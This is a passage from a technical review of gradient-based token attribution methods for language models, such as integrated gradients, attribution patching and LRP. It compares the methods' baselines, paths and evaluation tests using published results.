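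When asked for the most common colour, Llama 3 answered "red" for apples and "yellow" for bananas, but "green" for mixtures near the middle. Gemma 1, Mistral and, to some extent, Gemma 2 did the same. This shows that a midpoint can have a meaning of its own, although green is a plausible answer because some apples and all unripe bananas are green. If IG used "bananas" as the baseline for "apples", part of the average would come from gradients at points where the model answers "green".

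Marro and colleagues also varied what they call a token's duration, which multiplies its weight in the attention layers. When they gradually reduced the total duration of four copies of "apple" from 4 to 1, Llama 3's count of the fruits fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. Normalisation largely undoes the scaling of an embedding, but it does not undo this change in duration. A model can thus process a fraction of a token meaningfully, but multiplying the embedding by that fraction is a poor way to represent it.

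Reasoning models provide evidence on a larger scale. *Soft Thinking* (2025) lets a model reason in mixtures of tokens without retraining. At each step, the next input is the average of the likely tokens' embeddings, weighted by probability. Models can solve hard problems this way. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with ordinary reasoning on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The table gives average scores.

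| Model | Most likely token at each step | Sampled token | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.57 | 78.50 | 72.13 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.64 | 82.35 | 80.06 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.85 | 82.99 | 79.21 |

The scores show that these models still work when given mixtures of tokens, but this seems to be because the minor tokens in a mixture have little effect. Wu and colleagues found that the prediction after a mixture was usually almost identical to the prediction after its most likely token alone. They also mixed 60% of one token with 40% of another that had a different meaning. Traces of both appeared in the first two or three layers, but the 60% token dominated in later layers.

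Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, saw the same when they replaced single mixtures with their top tokens. In QwQ-32B, the internal vectors before and after the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. However, the mixtures were already nearly pure. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, the same as a two-token mixture with weights of about 96% and 4%. Good performance on such inputs is little evidence of how a model handles the middle of an IG path, where a token and a baseline have equal weight.

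*CoTS* (2026) warns that feeding a model one mixture after another can lead to unstable or repetitive text. Its method blends each mixture with a sampled token to reduce this risk. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) links this kind of collapse to off-distribution mixtures and notes that a model cannot use all mixtures equally well. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, QwQ-32B with *Soft Thinking* scored 83.33 with a rule that ends the mixed phase once the model is confident, and 73.33 without it.

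Training can expose a model to mixtures of tokens. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) uses them during reinforcement learning, but it mixes plausible next words with each other, not a word with [PAD].

### From sensible outputs to gradients

If the token with the larger share of the mixture mostly determines the output, the output changes mostly around the middle of the path. At the real token, the output has saturated and the gradient is small, as in the GATA network that outputs a probability. A path through mixtures helps here because it crosses the steep part, which the gradient at the token doesn't reflect.

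This argument covers one changing position in an otherwise normal text, as in the experiment with apples and bananas. Standard IG changes all positions at once, so halfway along the path no real tokens remain except where the baseline and the text agree. When a model reasons with mixtures of tokens, its input is closer to this case, but the question at the start still consists of real tokens.

Sensible outputs for one mixed position do not guarantee sensible IG scores for several. Take a text of two tokens, and let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the shares of the real token at each position. Add to the model's output the term

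$$30\,\lambda_1(1-\lambda_1)\,\lambda_2(1-\lambda_2)\,(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2).$$

This term is zero whenever either position holds a whole token, so no experiment that mixes one position at a time can detect it. It is also zero along the IG path, where $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$, so plotting the output along that path would not reveal it. Yet it raises the first token's IG score by 1 and lowers the second's by 1, so two scores of 2 would become 3 and 1. Nothing suggests that ordinary training produces exactly this term, but ruling out such effects would require mixing several positions in different proportions, which none of these experiments did systematically.

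## Which remedies exist for token attributions, and how well do they work?

Researchers have changed the path that IG follows, trained models on the baseline, and replaced artificial baselines with comparisons between real inputs. Most of these remedies score better than plain IG in published tests. Those scores are hard to trust because the choice of baseline token can matter more than the remedy, and the usual test deletes words, which also creates off-distribution inputs.

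### Paths that stay near real words

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced IG's straight line with a path that zigzags between words. From the current word, Discretized IG looks through the nearest neighbours in the vocabulary and picks an "anchor" word. It then adjusts the anchor until each coordinate lies between those of the current word and the baseline, which gives the next point on the path. The search continues from the anchor. The attribution adds up gradient times step along the way:

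$$\sum_k \nabla f(x^k)\cdot(x^{k+1}-x^k).$$

The adjusted points are no longer exact word embeddings, but they are closer to words than the points on a straight line. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.229 on SST2, a set of film-review sentences. All positions still move at once, so the intermediate texts are strings of loosely related words that do not form natural sentences.

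Sanyal and Ren tested discretized IG on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, each fine-tuned separately on three sets of film reviews. They masked the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured how far the model's confidence fell. Discretized IG did better than plain IG and the other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, with [PAD] as the baseline.

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, repeated the comparison with [MASK] as the baseline and got the opposite result. Plain IG beat Discretized IG in 26 of 27 cases (three measures for each of nine combinations of model and dataset).

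*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) keeps the anchor words but spaces them more evenly. It marks equally spaced points on the straight line and looks for an anchor near each one. It also uses [MASK] as the baseline. The method beat plain IG and Discretized IG on almost every measure in tests of BERT and DistilBERT on the same review datasets and a question-answering task. However, the plain-IG scores for SST2 are identical to Sanyal and Ren's [PAD] scores, so the new method seems to have differed from plain IG in its baseline as well as its path.

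The table compares the three papers' results for DistilBERT on SST2. A larger fall means the method picked more influential words.

| Method | Baseline | Source | Change in log-probability | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IG | [PAD] | Sanyal and Ren | −0.95 | 0.248 |
| Discretized IG | [PAD] | Sanyal and Ren | −1.22 | 0.310 |
| Uniform Discretized IG | [MASK] | Sinha Roy and Kundu | −1.65 | 0.389 |
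| Discretized IG | [MASK] | Enguehard | −1.69 | 0.384 |
| Plain IG | [MASK] | Enguehard | −1.96 | 0.445 |
| Sequential IG | [MASK] | Enguehard | −2.02 | 0.473 |

The rows should be roughly comparable, since gradient × input, which has no baseline, scored almost the same in Sanyal and Ren (−0.40) as in Enguehard (−0.41). Changing the baseline token improved plain IG by about 1.0, far more than routing the path through real words did. With [MASK] as the baseline, that routing made the results worse.

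The detours also make the scores less accurate and slower to compute. Sinha Roy and Kundu found that the scores' sum differed from the correct total by a median of 30% to 110% for Discretized IG and 15% to 31% for their own method, which is slower than the other two.

Sequential IG, Enguehard's own method, moves one word at a time from [MASK] to its real embedding and leaves the rest of the text alone. For each word $i$, the scores of the embedding dimensions $j$ then add up to

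$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{i,j} = f(x) - f(x \text{ with word } i \text{ replaced by [MASK]}).$$

Enguehard states this property, which makes the path unnecessary. Two ordinary runs of the model, one with the word and one with [MASK] in its place, give exactly the same number without gradients or mixtures of embeddings. A 25-word sentence takes 26 runs, compared with 1,250 gradient computations for Sequential IG with 50 steps. Sequential IG then divides all scores by a common factor, which doesn't change their order, so it is a slow way of computing occlusion with [MASK]. Enguehard needed about five days to explain BERT's predictions on 2,000 IMDB reviews with one graphics processor.

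Sequential IG beat plain IG in 23 of the 27 comparisons. Some advantage is expected, because the test masks words and Sequential IG measures the effect of masking a word. Even so, Sequential IG removes the dependence on mixtures, which neither of the word-based paths does.

These numbers are mainly of historical interest, because they come from small BERT-era classifiers and the more recent comparisons discussed below use either plain IG or methods that don't use a path.

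### Training the model on its baseline

A [MASK] baseline makes sense only if the model has learned to treat [MASK] as missing information. BERT learns this in pre-training, but fine-tuning on a classification task normally doesn't include the token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is one reason LIME often worked better on BERT when it replaced words with the "unknown word" token rather than [MASK]. It might also help explain why Aghababaei and colleagues found [MASK] slightly worse than the alternatives.

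*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters that is trained from the start to restore randomly masked tokens. Training draws a separate masking rate between 0 and 100% for each block of text, so the examples range from intact blocks to fully masked ones. An all-[MASK] baseline therefore resembles inputs the model was trained on.

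The paper describes the IG path from [MASK] to a real token as a series of states on which the model was trained. That holds for the two ends of the path, but masking never produces a vector that is half [MASK] and half token. The paper's formal definition of input attribution avoids the problem:

$$\alpha_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ with token } i \text{ masked}),$$

where $\ell$ is the logit of the output token. Both inputs are of a kind that training covers. If only one token moves, IG from [MASK] gives exactly this difference. If all tokens move together, as in standard IG, it generally doesn't, and the scores again depend on mixtures. The four interpretability measures that the paper tracks across model sizes concern human-readable concepts inside the model, so they are no evidence about its token scores.

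Few people can pre-train a model for the sake of its attributions, but fine-tuning a classifier takes less compute. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, added to each training batch a second copy of every text, with the same label but 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. Accuracy on normal texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. On texts with tokens removed, the models were up to 22.9 points more robust than those with standard training. Because this method produces a new model, it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

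### Swapping one real token for another

One can also do without a baseline and ask what would happen if token $a$ were token $b$. The first-order estimate is

$$(e_b - e_a)\cdot g.$$

Subtracting a constant $c$ from every embedding leaves the difference between two embeddings unchanged, since $(e_b - c) - (e_a - c) = e_b - e_a$. The shared offset that distorts gradient × input therefore cancels, as it does in the difference rule for DNA.

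The main advantage is speed. After one backward pass, multiplying the embedding matrix by the gradients gives an estimate for every possible token swap at every position, or five million swaps for a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000.

What doesn't cancel is the error from curvature. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $e_a$, the true change is

$$f(e_b) - f(e_a) = (e_b - e_a)\cdot g + \tfrac{1}{2}(e_b - e_a)^{\mathsf T} H\,(e_b - e_a) + \dots$$

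and the estimate keeps only the first term. In the earlier four-token vocabulary, the estimated effect of a swap from (3, 1) to (2, 0) is −1.5. Adding $-4(e_1-3)(e_1-2)$, which leaves all predictions unchanged, turns this estimate into +2.5.

Sasse and colleagues checked such estimates against real mutations in DNA. No comparable test seems to exist for token swaps in a language model, but two results give some indirect evidence.

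Discretized IG sums first-order estimates of the change in the model's output over steps between points near real words. Its errors of 30% to 110% suggest that steps of this size are often too large for a single gradient to estimate accurately, although the path moves all positions at once and ends at a baseline.

Hase and colleagues tested Taylor Search, a method inspired by HotFlip, which attacks text classifiers by swapping characters or words. Taylor Search looks for a small set of tokens that preserves the model's prediction, or one whose removal destroys it. It uses the gradient to choose which hidden token to reveal and which visible one to hide. Each method in the test could use about 1,000 passes through the model, and Taylor Search did worse than trying random sets in 19 of 20 comparisons. A poor search strategy could also have caused this, but the gradient clearly didn't guide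 the search well enough to make up for the passes it used.

### Patching between two prompts

The same subtraction works inside a network. In activation patching, one runs the model on two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and copies an internal activation from one run into the other. The effect on the output, for example on the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", shows how much that component matters. Every component needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once as

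$$(a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the activation on the original prompt and $a'$ the activation on the other. A constant that is part of both activations cancels. Applied to the embeddings, the formula is the token-swap estimate.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used attribution patching to score the connections between components and remove the weakest. The scoring takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Averaged over their tasks, the method recovered circuits (the parts of a model that carry out a task) better than existing automated methods, including those that actually patch activations. The estimates were good enough to rank connections on those tasks, but this doesn't show that each one is accurate.

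*AtP* (2024) identifies two ways in which attribution patching misses important components, one of which is saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with attention scores of 10 and 0, so it puts 99.995% of its weight on the first. If patching lowers the 10 to 0, the weight falls to 50%. The gradient predicts a fall of only 0.05 percentage points, about a thousandth of the real change. The remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the layers after them.

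The other problem is cancellation. A component may raise the output through one route and lower it through another, and a small error in either estimate can make the total look like zero. Randomly dropping parts of the gradient during the backward pass means the two effects don't cancel every time. In the paper's tests, attribution patching significantly outperformed the other approximations, and these two changes improved it further. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction that addresses curvature directly.

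Integrated gradients (IG) can also interpolate between two prompts. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Hanna and colleagues added IG to Syed and colleagues' method to make the resulting circuits more faithful.

For token scores, a path between two real prompts has clear advantages over one that starts from zeros. Between the two example prompts, only the country changes, and every other token stays real. IG then assigns the whole difference in output to that position, which is correct and can be computed without gradients. If several words differ, their scores again depend on mixtures of tokens. Tokens that the prompts share score zero, so ranking every token in a text requires many alternative prompts, and the averaged result is similar to the centred score.

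Even real interventions can miss redundancy if they change one component at a time. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) describes components in small transformers that sort numbers whose removal lowered accuracy by 3.1 points individually but 43.8 points together.

### Why do evaluations disagree?

The top-ranked gradient method varies between studies, partly because the studies address different questions. *GrAInS*, which ranked IG highest, judged attributions by their usefulness for steering. The researchers selected the three tokens with the strongest scores, measured how removing them changed the model's activations, and used that change to steer the model towards better answers. The table shows the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given context.

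| How the tokens were selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 50.08% |
| At random | 52.81% |
| Plain gradient | 55.36% |
| SmoothGrad | 58.17% |
| IG | 59.75% |

More than a quarter of the gain with IG also appeared with random tokens. The rest is good evidence that IG found tokens useful for steering, but the original answer may not have depended on those tokens. The researchers used only five IG steps, which may have helped. With a zero baseline, five steps sample the path at 20%, 40% and so on, skipping the stretch near zero where Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues found very large gradients.

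In the planted-token tests that Bastings and colleagues ran on BERT, the length of the gradient did best, and the results for IG varied with the setup. The table shows how often each method ranked the planted tokens at the top. In some tests a single token decides the label, and in others the order of two tokens does. SST2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and the toxicity data contain Wikipedia comments.

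| Method | SST2, one token | SST2, ordered pair | IMDB, one token | Toxicity, one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG of the logit, zeros | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| IG of the logit, [PAD] | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| IG of the logit, [MASK] | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| IG of the probability, [MASK] | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

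Integrated gradients (IG) scores from 0.28 to 0.99 on the IMDB test, depending on the baseline. Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the score by up to 0.41.

In BERT, integrated gradients (IG) from an all-zeros baseline had the same precision as gradient × input in all nine tests, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. This may be because normalisation undoes the shrinking of the embeddings along the path. The gradients would then differ only in length, and averaging them wouldn't change the ranking of the tokens.

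Normalisation may also explain the poor results for the mean of the gradient, a score that other researchers have used. BERT's first normalisation makes the derivatives at each embedding sum to zero, so in theory their mean is only rounding error. This error tends to be largest where the gradient is largest, but its sign is random. A planted token would then rank first slightly less than half the time, and the measured precision was 0.34 to 0.46.

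Changing the backward pass is a promising alternative for today's language models. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends the output's score back through the network, using a special rule for each type of layer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used LRP to explain errors by Qwen3 models on four benchmarks, specifically the difference between the logits of the wrong token and a better alternative. In one case, a model used a comma when asked to write a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style without commas. The gradient highlighted words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while LRP highlighted "not allowed" and "commas".

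Tan and colleagues then masked the highest-scoring tokens in 60 such cases until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with another version of LRP, and 3.7 with the plain gradient. The test did not include IG or gradient × input.

One can compute AttnLRP as gradient × input with modified gradients. Its last step is therefore a dot product with the embedding, so its scores still depend on where the origin is. Centring would remove that dependence here too.

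### What deletion tests measure

The comparisons of IG paths and the test of LRP all remove or mask words and measure how the output changes. Hase and colleagues object that a text with missing words is off-distribution for a model with standard training. Suppose someone trains BERT to rate the sentiment of single words, then explains each prediction by masking the word. Every explanation compares the prediction with the model's output for a lone [MASK]. The training data never included that input, so the output depends on the random initial weights and the training settings. This is the same problem as with off-simplex gradients in DNA, except that it affects the test as well as the attribution.

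The method of removing words measurably affects a model's accuracy. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens from each text in five ways and recorded the model's accuracy. With BERT on SST2, replacing tokens with zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with [MASK] tokens. Masking and blocking attention to the removed tokens lowered accuracy the least. An attribution method that uses the same replacement as the test may therefore have an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

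Training a model on texts with missing tokens can change which attribution method performs better. On SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence implies another, the researchers measured how much confidence the model lost when it saw only the selected tokens. With standard training, it lost 11.9 points with tokens selected by Anchors, a method that searches for tokens sufficient for the prediction, and 20.0 with those selected by LIME. When the training texts had missing tokens, the loss was 31.0 points with Anchors and 27.1 with LIME.

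Deletion scores are also easy to optimise directly. A random search, which tries random sets of tokens and keeps the best, beat IG with a [MASK] baseline in all 20 comparisons. Such a search can pick words whose deletion happens to produce an extreme output, even if they reveal little about how the model reads the intact text, so a good deletion score is weak evidence on its own.

Planted-shortcut tests evaluate attributions without deleting tokens. Bastings and colleagues added 20% more examples to a dataset and inserted new tokens into them that determined the label. A model trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on texts with planted tokens, while one trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing. The first model must therefore rely on the planted tokens, and a faithful attribution should rank them highest. The test texts resemble the training data, so they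 are not off-distribution the way texts with missing words are. When a label depended on two tokens, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single planted tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a planted token alone wouldn't mark a text as artificial.

Planted shortcuts test attribution methods only on simple rules about the presence or order of words, and they require training a model for the purpose. They don't show whether a method ranks moderately important words correctly. The published results come from one training run per setting, and the ranking of methods differs between BERT and LSTMs. Someone working with a current language model would therefore have to plant shortcuts in a fine-tuned copy of that model instead of relying on the 2021 ranking.

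### What can one check in a single run?

A few hundred extra runs of the model are enough to test the attribution for one text. One backward pass gives the gradient $g$ at every position, which can be used to compute both the ordinary score $e_t\cdot g$ and the centred score $(e_t - \bar e)\cdot g$. If the two scores give different top tokens, the position of the origin is influencing the ranking, and the centred score is safer.

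IG is worth running with two baselines, such as the mean embedding and a real text of the same length. Some disagreement is normal because IG measures attributions relative to the baseline. But if a token ranks first with one baseline and near the bottom with the other, no single ranking describes its importance. Checking completeness for each baseline shows whether there are enough integration steps.

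Real token swaps are the most informative check because they test the model's behaviour directly. One could take the ten highest-scoring tokens and ten others at random, replace each with 20 different tokens, and compare the 400 changes in output with the estimates $(e_b - e_t)\cdot g$. Replacements that fit the context are better than random ones, which can make the sentence meaningless. If the estimates and the real changes disagree, centring won't help, because the shared offset already cancels in the difference $e_b - e_t$. In that case, the average real change from replacing a token is a better score for it than anything computed from the gradient.

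These swaps can still miss important tokens with low scores. *AtP* suggests looking for them by setting aside the high-scoring components and patching random subsets of the rest. The same idea works for text. With 80 low-scoring tokens, one can replace a random ten at a time. After 30 runs, any given token has a 98% chance of having been replaced at least once. If the output changes sharply for some groups, the attribution has probably missed something, and replacing smaller parts of those groups can show which tokens are responsible.
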